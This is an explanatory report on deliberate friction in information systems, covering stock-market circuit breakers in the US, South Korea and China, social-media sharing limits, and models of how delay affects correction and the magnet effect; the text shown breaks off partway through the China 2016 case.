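# Deliberate friction as a safeguard in fast AI-driven information systems

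## What deliberate friction is and how delay could help correction

Deliberate friction is any delay, cap or extra step that a system's operator adds on purpose to slow its users' actions. Stock exchanges, messaging apps and social networks all use it. An exchange may stop trading for fifteen minutes after a steep fall in prices (a trading halt, or circuit breaker), or hold incoming orders for a fraction of a second (a speed bump). A messaging app may cap the number of chats a user can forward a message to at once (a forwarding limit). A social network may ask users to think again before they share something (a sharing prompt), or stop recommending a fast-growing post until someone has reviewed it (a virality circuit breaker). When the friction is only a wait, the length of that wait is called the imposed latency, and it ranges from microseconds on an exchange to hours on a platform.

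Software designers mostly treat friction as a defect. The Center for American Progress, in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* (2020), defined it as "anything that inhibits user action within a digital interface", and companies try hard to remove it because easy sharing keeps people on the site. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, distinguish protective friction, which is open, intended and non-commercial, from sludge and dark patterns. Sludge is excessive friction, such as bureaucratic form-filling, and dark patterns are interface tricks that steer people into choices they did not mean to make. Frischmann and Benesch, in *Friction in Design Regulation*, mention several forms protective friction can take, including a time delay before a post appears, a notice that nudges the reader to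 deliberate, and a question that tests whether users understand what they are about to agree to.

Friction can do three different things, one of which is to give someone time to correct an error. Ellen Goodman's essay *Digital Information Fidelity and Friction* (2020), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of broadcasters delaying live programmes by five to seven seconds. That is long enough for a producer to cut the sound, but the delay helps only if a producer is listening.

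Friction can also make each share or trade take more effort or money, so that fewer happen. This works without anyone checking anything, because the more friction users meet, the less likely they are to finish the action. The drawback is that it deters good and bad actions alike. In a computer model of a social network built by Jahn and colleagues, prompts that blocked some of the sharing reduced the number of posts but didn't change their average quality. That result follows almost directly from the model's set-up, since the prompts blocked posts regardless of quality, but a real cap that ignores content does the same.

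The remaining function of delay is to remove the advantage of being fastest. In Goodman's example, the IEX stock exchange runs all trades through extra cable so that traders closer to the exchange gain nothing from their position. Such a delay is far too short for a person to notice a mistake, let alone repair one. Its purpose is fairness between traders, so it should be assessed separately from the hope that slowness helps correction.

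### Where the idea came from

The modern history begins with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of US share prices, lost almost 23 percent in one day. Reports of trades ran late, and the next day several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that clearing houses, the firms that settle trades, had failed. The *Brady Report* (1988), by a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, recommended trading halts agreed in advance. The task force argued partly that halts had happened anyway, when order systems clogged and telephone lines jammed, and it thought planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

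The task force expected trading halts to have three benefits. First, a halt would let firms settle up and make sure that everyone was solvent. Second, it would give traders time to evaluate and exchanges time to publicise the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which might attract bargain hunters. Third, writing halts into the rules would make it harder for large investors to convince themselves that they could sell huge amounts quickly. The first two benefits come from the delay itself, while the third is a deterrent that would work even on days without a halt. The task force also conceded that a halt may lock investors into their positions.

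US exchanges adopted the first coordinated circuit breakers in October 1988, halting trading for one hour after the Dow had fallen 250 points from the previous close and for two hours after it had fallen 400. Kodres recalls in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* (2020) that the hope was that a time-out might prevent prices from overshooting, not necessarily that it would change their direction.

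WhatsApp limited forwarding in response to mob violence in India. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported that by July 2018 rumours had contributed to roughly a dozen deaths there since May, and the Indian government was pressing the company to act. WhatsApp announced a test in *More changes to forwarding* (2018). It limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at once and removed the quick-forward button next to photos and videos there. Elsewhere the limit was 20 chats. In January 2019 WhatsApp lowered it to five worldwide, saying that the test had "significantly reduced" forwarding, though it gave no figure.

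WhatsApp encrypts messages from end to end, so the company cannot see which content is going viral, or where. Its forwarding limit therefore had to apply to harmless messages as well as lynching rumours. Users could also get around the limit. Poynter pointed out that a user could forward a message again to another five chats, and fact-checkers in Brazil had already seen people save images and send them as new messages to remove the "forwarded" label.

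In a February 2020 essay, Goodman proposed that social media platforms interrupt any communication that passes a certain threshold of circulation and have a person review it, citing stock exchanges' circuit breakers as a precedent. That August, as false claims about COVID-19 spread widely, two groups made the idea more specific. One of them, the US think tank Center for American Progress, proposed that platforms stop recommending fast-growing coronavirus posts that resembled known misinformation and prioritize them for fact-checking. People could still share the posts in the meantime.

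Goodman and Karen Kornbluh, in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* (2020), went further and proposed stopping the sharing itself. They looked at the 300 top-performing new Facebook posts from public pages within a 12-hour period, on several days, and set the trigger at 100,000 interactions in 12 hours, the level that separated the biggest posts from the rest. Roughly one public-page post in ten thousand would reach it. People could still view a halted post, but anyone who tried to share it would see a warning until reviewers had removed or released the post. They admitted that the trigger would often be too high, especially for posts from untrustworthy sites, so the measure's coverage, meaning the share of harmful items to which it applies, might be low.

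The analogy with the stock market is weaker than it looks. After a trading halt, buyers and sellers correct the price themselves, without an official deciding what it should be. A halted post stays halted until someone acting for the platform judges it, so a platform that copies the exchanges needs reviewers to make decisions that an exchange can leave to traders.

### The timing argument

The case for slowing things down rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a false post starts with N0 people and that the number it has reached doubles every d minutes, its doubling time. A correction, label or removal takes effect at time T after publication, the correction time. The number of people reached by then is

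N0 × 2^(T/d)

for as long as there are new people left to reach.

If a post starts with 100 people and its audience doubles every 30 minutes, it reaches 25,600 people by the time a correction arrives four hours later. Halving the speed, so that the audience doubles every 60 minutes, reduces that number to 1,600, or by about 94 percent. If the correction takes 15 hours, the slower post reaches about 3.3 million people. At the faster rate the number would be about 107 billion, so the post would have saturated any audience long before the correction.

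Only the ratio of the doubling time T to the correction time d matters here, so doubling T helps exactly as much as halving d. This is the best argument for friction where quick correction is hard. Friction may also help accuracy. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that very fast removal may catch more legitimate posts by mistake. If a post spreads at half the speed, reviewers can take twice as long over it for the same reach.

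By the same ratio, if the correction takes 15 hours, the doubling time would have to be 3.75 hours to hold the post to 1,600 people, so a measure that lengthens it from 30 minutes to 60 would fall far short.

The doubling times in the worked example are roughly realistic for an extreme case. Goodman and Kornbluh cite a July 2020 video that promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine as a miracle cure for COVID-19 and drew 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours. If its views had grown at a constant rate, they would have doubled about every 41 minutes starting from 100 views, or about every 66 minutes starting from 10,000. These are rough estimates, because views are not people and no real post grows so evenly.

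Engagement with most posts also ends quickly. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed public Facebook posts from 2,551 US news sources around the Capitol riot of January 2021. In normal times, 90 percent of likes, comments and shares came within 30 hours of posting, and removal at a median of 21 hours prevented only about a fifth of the predicted engagement. They recommended research into slowing diffusion. Correction often takes even longer. Illegal content stayed up for days or weeks on most of the platforms that Truong and colleagues audited. Corrections also rarely reach the same audience as the false post, so they may never undo the damage from its reach at time T.

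Unlike slower growth, a pure pause reduces a post's reach at correction only if people work on the correction during it. Suppose the platform imposes a one-hour freeze on the earlier post, which doubles its reach every 30 minutes and needs four hours to correct. If reviewers work through the freeze, the correction still arrives four hours after publication, but the post has grown for only three hours and reached 6,400 people. If nobody works on it during the freeze, the correction arrives after five hours, and the post has grown for four hours and reached 25,600 people, the same as without a pause. In general, if correctors use a share u of a pause of length P, reach at correction is N0 × 2^((T − uP)/d).

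The first use of circuit breakers by US exchanges, on 27 October 1997, came close to the empty pause. A fall of 350 points, the first trigger at the time, halted trading for 30 minutes. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission interviewed the most active firms for their *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). A few had used the halt to check on orders and systems, but the vast majority had just waited. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, prices fell to the next trigger, which closed the market for the day. This is weak evidence against halts in general, because the market had fallen only 4.54 percent when the first one began, trading had been orderly, and there was probably little to correct.

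Slower growth helps correctors even without such coordination, but it can also delay the start of review. Reviewers often find a post because it is spreading, and Goldstein and colleagues note that popularity and user complaints are among the usual prompts for human review. A slower post therefore comes to their attention later, so T grows along with d. Suppose that review begins once a post has reached 10,000 people and takes two hours. By the end of review, the post has reached 160,000 people if its audience doubles every 30 minutes, but 40,000 if it doubles every 60 minutes. This large reduction comes only from slower spread during the two hours of review. The extra hours the slower post took to reach 10,000 people didn't help, because review had not yet begun.

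If no correction ever comes, slower growth may only postpone the same result. A post that starts with 100 people and can interest ten million needs between 16 and 17 doublings to reach them all. That takes a little over eight hours at the faster rate and less than 17 at the slower, so within a day the post has reached the same number of people in both cases.

Friction can delay a post's spread or reduce it, depending on whether it affects the time between shares or the number of shares. If each person who sees a post brings in R new viewers on average, after a typical gap g, the doubling time is roughly g × ln 2 / ln R. (Goodman and Kornbluh use the epidemiologists' term R-naught for a post's rate of infection.) A compulsory wait that lengthens g but leaves R unchanged only makes the post reach people later. An extra step that makes some people give up on sharing lowers R. Starting from R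 = 2, a step that stops a quarter of all shares lowers R to 1.5 and lengthens the doubling time by about 70 percent. A step that stops slightly more than half brings R below 1, and the post dies out even if nobody corrects it. In practice, compulsory waits also lower R, because some users lose interest before they can share and news goes stale.

The usefulness of a form of friction depends on how much it slows growth and whether anyone uses the extra time. Succeeding at one doesn't guarantee the other. WhatsApp can slow forwarding, but it cannot read the messages, so recipients and any fact-checkers they ask must do the checking. An exchange can halt all trading and gain very little if traders just wait for it to resume.

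## Market-wide trading halts and what happens after them

A market-wide halt stops trading in all of a country's shares when an index falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. US exchanges use the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. They stop trading for 15 minutes if it falls 7 percent, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. Whether the pause helps depends partly on what traders can do with their orders during it and on how trading restarts.

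### From trigger to reopening auction

During trading hours, the S&P 500's publisher calculates the index every second. The data processors that distribute US share prices check each value against the thresholds and alert the exchanges when the index crosses one. The exchange that lists each share then halts trading in it, and the other exchanges follow. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes this sequence in detail. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator wrote the report, with advisers from trading and investment firms such as Citadel Securities, Virtu and BlackRock.

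In March 2020 the system halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time. Trading in index futures, contracts that let traders bet on the future level of an index, stopped about a minute late. Staff at CME, the Chicago exchange where the futures trade, halted them by hand after hearing of the trigger on a conference call. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during the delay.

During the halt, a share's home exchange generally keeps accepting orders and cancellations but doesn't match buyers with sellers. Bids can therefore rise above offers, whereas in normal trading the exchange would match them at once. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (Connault, 2020) gives an example from 9 March 2020 involving QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies. Just before QQQ reopened, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Buy and sell orders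 balanced at around $193, with roughly 25,000 shares on each side.

A reopening auction matches buy and sell orders at a single price, chosen so that as many shares as possible change hands. A seller willing to accept $187 would still have received about $193. This protects people who panic, if enough calmer people have entered orders on the other side. Other exchanges resume trading a share only after its home exchange has reopened it.

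South Korea's rules look similar, but the waiting period comes before the exchange collects orders. According to Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*, trading stops after the KOSPI, the country's main share index, has been down more than 8 percent for one minute. For the next 20 minutes, investors can cancel orders but can't place new ones. The exchange then collects orders for a 10-minute single-price auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), so ordinary trading stops for 30 minutes in all.

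| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Fall that triggers each stage | 7, 13 and 20 percent | 8, 15 and 20 percent, lasting one minute |
| Length of the first two stages | 15 minutes | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
| Orders during the halt | New orders and cancellations, with some exceptions | Cancellations only |
| No first or second stage | From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close | In the last 40 minutes |
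| Third stage | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each stage can occur only once a day. In Korea, the second and third stages also require the index to have fallen a further 1 percent since the previous stage.

The Korean design gives investors longer to think before they commit, but less information, because for 20 minutes no new bids or offers arrive to show where the price might settle. US traders can watch the orders build up, but some see more than others. Connault found that the public data feed carries almost no updates during a halt. Traders who pay for the exchanges' own feeds see nearly as much detail as usual.

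### The flash crash and the halts on single stocks

The US thresholds for market-wide halts have changed several times. Exchanges set them at 10, 20 and 30 percent in 1998, after the unnecessary closure of October 1997, and those levels were still in force during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. The drop did not trigger a market-wide halt because it stayed below 10 percent.

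A much smaller mechanism did operate. At about 2:45, after a rapid 5 percent fall, CME's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini, a heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract, for five seconds. The futures steadied when trading resumed and soon recovered. It is hard to tell from one event how much of the recovery was due to the pause, because prices might have turned anyway.

The pause also covered only the futures. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent below their 2:40 price, and some traded at one penny. Regulators responded by approving halts for individual stocks, and exchanges lowered the market-wide thresholds to today's 7, 13 and 20 percent.

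A system called Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced those single-stock halts. It prevents trades outside a band around each stock's average price over the past five minutes. The band is normally 5 percent either way for large stocks and 10 percent for smaller ones. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the home exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes. The system can therefore catch an error in one stock while the rest of the market trades normally.

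Trading halts work less well when hundreds of securities hit their limits together. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall at the opening, exchanges halted many exchange-traded funds, some repeatedly. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. If the fund is halted, or some of the shares in it haven't opened, traders can't complete that trade safely. They may then stay away, leaving the fund with few buyers when it reopens and making another halt more likely.

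The way a fund reopens may affect how soon it halts again. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX extended a reopening auction when the price would have landed outside a set range, but Nasdaq didn't yet do this. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without such extensions were more likely to hit a single-stock pause within 5 or 30 minutes of reopening. This is only suggestive, because the funds on each exchange differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that an auction should wait for enough orders to arrive.

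### The four US halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt had taken effect on only one day before 2020. As the COVID-19 pandemic spread that year, US exchanges halted all trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 percent threshold.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
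| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The S&P 500 fell further at some point after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed more than 7 percent down, but it never reached the second threshold. On 9 March the index rose after the reopening until it was only 5.5 percent down, then lost those gains. On 18 March it fell further before recovering.

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, before all stocks had started trading, which made the trigger erratic. Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically, while the New York Stock Exchange's opening is partly manual. Connault found that by 9:30:03 on 9 March, every Nasdaq-listed stock in the S&P 500 had traded, but only 200 of the 369 New York-listed ones had. The index uses the previous day's closing price for any stock that hasn't traded, so it understated the fall. SPY, a fund that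 tracks the same index, had been down 7 percent since about 9:10 in trading before the opening. With up-to-date prices, the halt would have come at 9:30:01, over four minutes earlier.

The reopening was uneven too. In the index, 28 New York-listed stocks still hadn't traded that day when the halt ended at 9:49:13, and the last of them first traded at 10:03:44. Until then, investors could sell some of their holdings but not others, and the index was again partly based on old prices. Some of the index's apparent fall before the halt, and some of its movement afterward, therefore came from old prices being updated. A study that measures the effect of a halt from the index alone would include these updates in its estimate.

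Futures and shares also followed different rules before the opening. Overnight rules stopped S&P 500 futures from falling more than 5 percent, and the futures hit that limit on 9, 12 and 16 March. SPY had no such limit and kept falling. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver supported the halts but wanted the exchanges to coordinate the early-morning rules. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent. It also began reopening futures five minutes before the end of a 15-minute share halt, to give share traders a live price before the auction.

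### Did the halts calm prices?

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Its main evidence was quote volatility, the typical change from one second to the next in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. This volatility was high before the halts and subsided quickly after the reopening auctions. The group compared the four days with halts to the quiet market of January 2020 and to the other, more turbulent trading days between 24 February and 1 May.

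The report describes the result inconsistently. It concludes that volatility settled near its January level, but its detailed analysis shows this mostly for exchange-traded funds. Volatility in general fell only to the level of the other turbulent days, which is a less impressive result. The first minutes of trading are also usually the most volatile, so some of the decline on the three early-halt days would have happened without any halt.

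A study by the research unit of the World Federation of Exchanges, the trade association for exchanges and clearing houses, had similar findings. The researchers used intraday trade and quote data for stocks just above and just below the cut-off for S&P 500 membership to compare returns, volatility, trading costs and the balance of buy and sell orders before and after each halt. The association's announcement, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also placed fewer aggressive orders just before the halts, which is evidence against a rush to sell before a halt. However, China's experience in January 2016 and a theoretical model by Chen and co-authors suggest that such a rush can occur.

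The announcement gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The abstract of the World Federation of Exchanges paper lists lower trading costs among the benefits, while the trade publication Investment Executive reported that the study found wider bid-ask spreads after the halts. Both can be true if they refer to different cost measures or periods, but then whether costs fell depends heavily on the measure chosen. The study also found that the firms that supply buy and sell quotes became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock halts.

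The association's members run the exchanges that impose these halts, so they have an interest in the finding that halts work. That is a reason to look closely at the design, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. The same concern applies to the Working Group.

The study compares S&P 500 members with very similar stocks just outside the index. The exchanges halted both groups at the same moment, so the comparison can only show whether index membership changes the effect of a halt, and the researchers found no significant difference. To judge the effect of the halt itself, they had only the change from before to after, and panic may fade within 15 minutes even without a halt.

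*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to deal with this through a method called difference-in-differences, applied to detailed trading records from March 2020. The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that experienced the event:

effect = (H_after − H_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Here H is the outcome with a halt and C is the outcome in the comparison. The estimate is right only if, without the halt, H would have changed by as much as C did.

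The study found that the halts raised realised volatility and quoted spreads immediately after reopening. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, which resembles the bargain hunting that the Brady task force had hoped for. The study concluded that halts help stabilise markets, although they worsen conditions at first.

Researchers struggle to find a comparison group for a market-wide halt because it stops every US stock, leaving no similar stocks trading. They can use the same stocks on other days, but those days had no halt because they were calmer. They can also use foreign markets, but these trade different companies at different hours and react to the US halt themselves.

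Suppose the spread on a stock widens from 5 cents before a halt to 15 cents after it, and from 5 to 8 cents on a comparison day. The formula gives an effect of (15 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 7 cents, so the halt seems to have made trading more expensive. But if the day of the halt was so much worse than the comparison day that the spread would have widened to 20 cents without the halt, then the halt narrowed the spread by 5 cents and the estimate has the wrong sign.

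The two designs probably err in opposite directions. A before-and-after comparison tends to overstate the benefit of a halt, because some of the panic would have faded anyway. Comparing with calmer days tends to make the halt look worse, because the effects of a severe day get attributed to it. This may partly explain why one study emphasises calmer trading while the other finds more volatility and wider spreads just after reopening, although the studies also use different measures.

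The best comparison would be between days when the market fell slightly more than 7 percent and days when it fell slightly less, but there are hardly any such days. The nearest miss in March 2020 was on the 11th, when the S&P 500 was down 6.07 percent at its lowest. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the index had fallen at least 7 percent below the previous close, including the four in 2020.

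News also kept arriving after the halts. Barhat (2020), in *Can Circuit Breakers Calm a Market Panic?*, recounts that on 12 March the US central bank's offer of $1.5 trillion in support lifted prices only briefly. Prices slid late on 16 March after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. The closing prices in the table are therefore weak evidence of the halts' effect. The evidence does support the conclusion that exchanges can stop and restart the whole market without a breakdown, but it is unknown whether the pause made prices calmer than they would otherwise have been.

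### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has since had far more cases. The Korea Exchange halted the KOSPI ten times in 2026 up to 4 December: on 4 and 9 March, 8, 23 and 26 June, 7, 13, 28 and 29 July, and 6 November.

News reports number these halts differently because The Korea Times miscounted once. Its *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) correctly called the 13 July halt the seventh of the year, but a later article with the same headline also called the 28 July halt the seventh. The newspaper then counted the 29 July halt as the eighth. It was the ninth, as Park (2026) reported in *Unprecedented Market Panic, 'Circuit Breakers' Triggered for Two Consecutive Days*, and the 15th in the KOSPI's history. The newspaper's count was correct again by November, when *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called the halt on the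 6th the tenth. These totals exclude the KOSDAQ, a smaller Korean market that has its own halts and had four of them by the end of July.

Ten of the KOSPI's 16 halts since the system began in 2000 came in one year. Kim's *코스피, 7거래일 만에 상승세 꺾여…5% 급락 마감* (2026) reported that the index closed down 5.01 percent on 4 December without another halt. The exchange used only a "sidecar" that day, a milder measure that briefly suspends orders from trading programs. Sidecars had become almost routine by then. Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026) counted 62 on the KOSPI that year by 25 November, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years.

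Prices followed no clear pattern after these halts. Of the six between 23 June and 29 July, three were followed by a further fall by the close and three by a partial recovery. On 23 June, the KOSPI was down 8.07 percent at the halt and 9.99 percent at the close. Bloomingbit's *Kospi triggers fourth circuit breaker of the year* described the loss as the biggest one-day drop on record in index points. On 13 July, the index was down 8.08 percent at the halt and 8.95 percent at the close, according to Kwon's (2026) *KOSPI Breaks Below 7,000… Seven Circuit Breakers Triggered This Year Alone*. On 28 July, it closed down about 10.8 percent, calculated from index levels published that day and the next.

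The recoveries came on 26 June, 7 July and 29 July, when the KOSPI closed between 4.9 and 6 percent down. But the index can fall much further after a halt before recovering by the close. On 29 July it was up 3.4 percent in the morning, down 8.17 percent at the halt and down 12.63 percent at its lowest, before closing down 5.98 percent. Money Today's *"All ants will die," screams erupt... unprecedented two-day consecutive 'circuit breaker'* (2026) reported that institutions bought a net 3.1 trillion won of shares over the day while private and foreign investors sold. The institutions may have been the bargain hunters that halts are supposed to attract, but the daily total doesn't show whether they bought because of the halt.

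Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) found that the KOSPI rose on the day after nine of the first 12 halts. Markets often bounce after very large falls even without a halt, so these gains don't show whether the halts helped. The pattern also weakened in July. The index fell another 5.4 percent on the day after the 7 July halt, and the 28 July halt was followed by another on the 29th.

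Published explanations come mainly from brokers, who cite structural changes in the market as well as bad news. Five of the first seven halts in 2026 followed the launch in late May of leveraged funds tied to two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. Such a fund multiplies a stock's daily gains and losses, and to keep doing so it has to sell after a fall. A fund with 100 won of investors' money that aims to double a stock's daily return needs 200 won of exposure to the stock. If the stock drops 10 percent, the exposure shrinks to 180 won and the investors' money to 80 won. The fund now needs only 160 won of exposure, so it must sell 20 won's worth when the price is already falling. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may also have to sell when their brokers demand more cash.

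The timing fits this explanation, but conflict in the Middle East and doubts about spending on AI were also pushing down the same shares. There are at least enough Korean cases for researchers to begin comparing days when the index fell just past 8 percent with days when it stopped just short, which the few cases in March 2020 didn't allow.

### What people can do with the time

A pause of 15 or 20 minutes gives investors time to read the news, cancel orders they no longer want, phone clients and find cash. It also lets back offices catch up. Kodres says the clearing house behind a futures exchange can use the break to check whether its member firms are still creditworthy and to demand extra payments from those with losses. She considers this back-office work more important than it sounds, because traders who suspect that their orders aren't going through will panic further.

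It is harder to establish whether traders do any of this. Connault found in the order records for 9 March 2020 that new orders arrived throughout the halt. At some moments, many orders disappeared together while nothing else was happening in the market, which looks like people stepping in to override their programs. SEC staff heard about less activity in 1997, when most firms simply waited. Computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, as Connault notes, so a halt of that length makes sense only if people have decisions to make.

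This helps explain why a five-second halt could be enough in 2010. The futures had fallen so fast because buy orders had run out, not because news had made American companies worth 9 percent less than they had been fifteen minutes earlier. Trading programs could supply new buy orders within seconds, without anyone having to understand what had gone wrong. A short halt could also interrupt a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level.

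In March 2020 investors were trying to work out what a pandemic would do to the economy, and a 15-minute halt was too short for them to find out. In Korea, leveraged funds that have to sell after a 10 percent fall still have to sell after a 20-minute halt, unless the price recovers. The halt can help only by giving buyers time to arrive. If they don't, the funds make the same sales half an hour later.

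## Whether an approaching halt speeds up the fall

A trading halt can affect prices before it begins, because everyone can watch the index approach the threshold. An investor who must sell today and fears getting stuck will sell before the halt. If many investors do the same, their orders push the index down to the threshold and cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. Where it is strong, the prospect of a halt causes some of the falls halts are supposed to interrupt.

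### Why traders might hurry, or stay

Suppose a fund has to sell a large block of shares before the close. Selling slowly usually gets a better price, because new buyers have time to arrive between orders. Let c be the extra cost of selling everything at once, L the loss if a halt locks the fund in, and p the chance that this happens. The fund should hurry when

p × L > c

If selling in a hurry costs 0.5 percent of the block's value and being stuck in a halt would cost 5 percent, the fund sells at once when it puts the chance of a halt above 10 percent. Its sales lower the index, which raises everyone else's estimate of that chance, including the estimates of funds that had been willing to wait.

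The standard version of the argument comes from Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). His model has two trading periods and a group of traders who need to trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, such as a need for cash. They would normally split their orders between the two periods, but if there is a circuit breaker and the price nears its limit, they bring orders forward, even though this is a worse way to trade. The bunched orders move the price further and make a halt more likely. Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a large market and a smaller one. Some traders then switch to the smaller market. That market gains liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) but becomes more volatile, while the large market loses liquidity and becomes calmer.

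Albert Kyle had taken a more favourable view of halts in 1988. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, summarise his argument, which is largely about the risks of trading with others in a fast fall. A firm that offers to buy may be dealing with sellers who know more than it does, or with traders who can't pay what they owe. A halt gives the firm time to deal with both risks. A firm that knows it has this protection may be more willing to keep buying as the price drops, and the approach of a halt would then slow the fall.

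These arguments don't contradict each other. Sellers may hurry while buyers gain confidence, and theory alone can't establish which effect is larger.

### A model with an optimist and a pessimist

A magnet effect can arise without ignorance or panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives one from investors' disagreement about the future. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism in a market whose only flaw is the halt.

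The model has a single share, which represents the whole stock market, and a safe bond. The share pays one dividend at the end of the day. News about the dividend arrives continuously and everyone sees it, but two groups of investors interpret it differently. Group A has correct beliefs about how fast the expected dividend grows. Group B overreacts, becoming more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Both groups try to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at the end of the day. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, they refuse any risk of losing everything, however small.

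On an ordinary day, the more optimistic group borrows from the other to buy extra shares. This is safe as long as the market is open, because borrowers can sell shares and repay their loans if the price falls. The price S lies between the two groups' valuations, and the richer group has more influence on it:

1/S = w_A/S_A + w_B/S_B

Here S_A and S_B are the prices that would hold if everyone shared A's or B's beliefs, and w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of total wealth.

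The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α) × S_0, where S_0 is the opening price and α is the largest fall the rule allows. After that, borrowers can't sell, and a bad enough dividend would wipe them out. The optimists therefore have to sell shares to repay all their loans by the time the market closes. Only the pessimists can buy those shares. They had been keeping part of their money in loans, and they will put all of it into shares only if the price is low enough for their own forecast. So the price at the halt equals the pessimists' valuation, however little of the market's wealth they own.

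Suppose that after bad news the optimists value the share at 100 and the pessimists at 90. If the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker is about 98.9. At a halt it would be 90, nearly nine points lower. If each group owns half the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker is about 94.7, so the gap is less than five points. This is why Chen and his co-authors find, surprisingly, that a circuit breaker adds most to volatility when the pessimists are a small minority.

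Optimists reduce their borrowing as the threshold approaches, so the price moves gradually from the weighted average towards the pessimists' valuation instead of dropping all at once when the halt begins. Bad news then lowers the price both by reducing the expected dividend and by making a halt more likely, which gives the pessimists' view more influence. The same news therefore moves the price more near the threshold than far from it. The effect of news on the chance of a halt is negligible far from the threshold and generally grows as the price falls, then disappears at the very end, when the price would almost certainly have reached the threshold anyway.

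In this model, the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices is a misleading measure of a circuit breaker's success. A tight threshold reduces the typical gap and makes enormous gaps rarer, mostly because trading has stopped. But it also makes medium-sized gaps more common and can substantially raise volatility while the market is open.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, describes how the researchers tested the model on trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. They measured how trading changed as the market got closer to the nearest threshold. Volatility rose increasingly fast, trading volume increased, and large falls became more common relative to large rises.

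All of this matches the model, but most of it would probably happen without a halt too, since falling markets tend to be volatile and busy. The acceleration near the threshold is better evidence, though it comes from very few days because the US market reached the threshold only in March 2020.

Those days are also a poor test of whether share investors rush to sell as a halt approaches. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts, but three of the four halts came so soon after the opening that there was little time for a rush in ordinary share trading.

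By 2024, Chen and colleagues had concluded that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. The 2017 draft of their paper had emphasised that a closure prevents investors from sharing risk, for example by stopping a fund that can no longer afford losses from selling to one that can. A closure does harm if people trade mainly to share risk, but it can protect them from bad bets if they trade mainly because some of them hold irrational beliefs. The balance between these motives is hard to observe, so the result is of limited use to a regulator who has to choose a threshold.

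### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China provides the best-known case of an apparent magnet effect. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. China's securities regulator asked for public comments on a circuit breaker in September, announced the final rule on 4 December and put it into force on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5 percent in either direction from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7 percent, the market would close for the rest of the day.

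The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again three days later.

| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | about 1:27 p.m. | about 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

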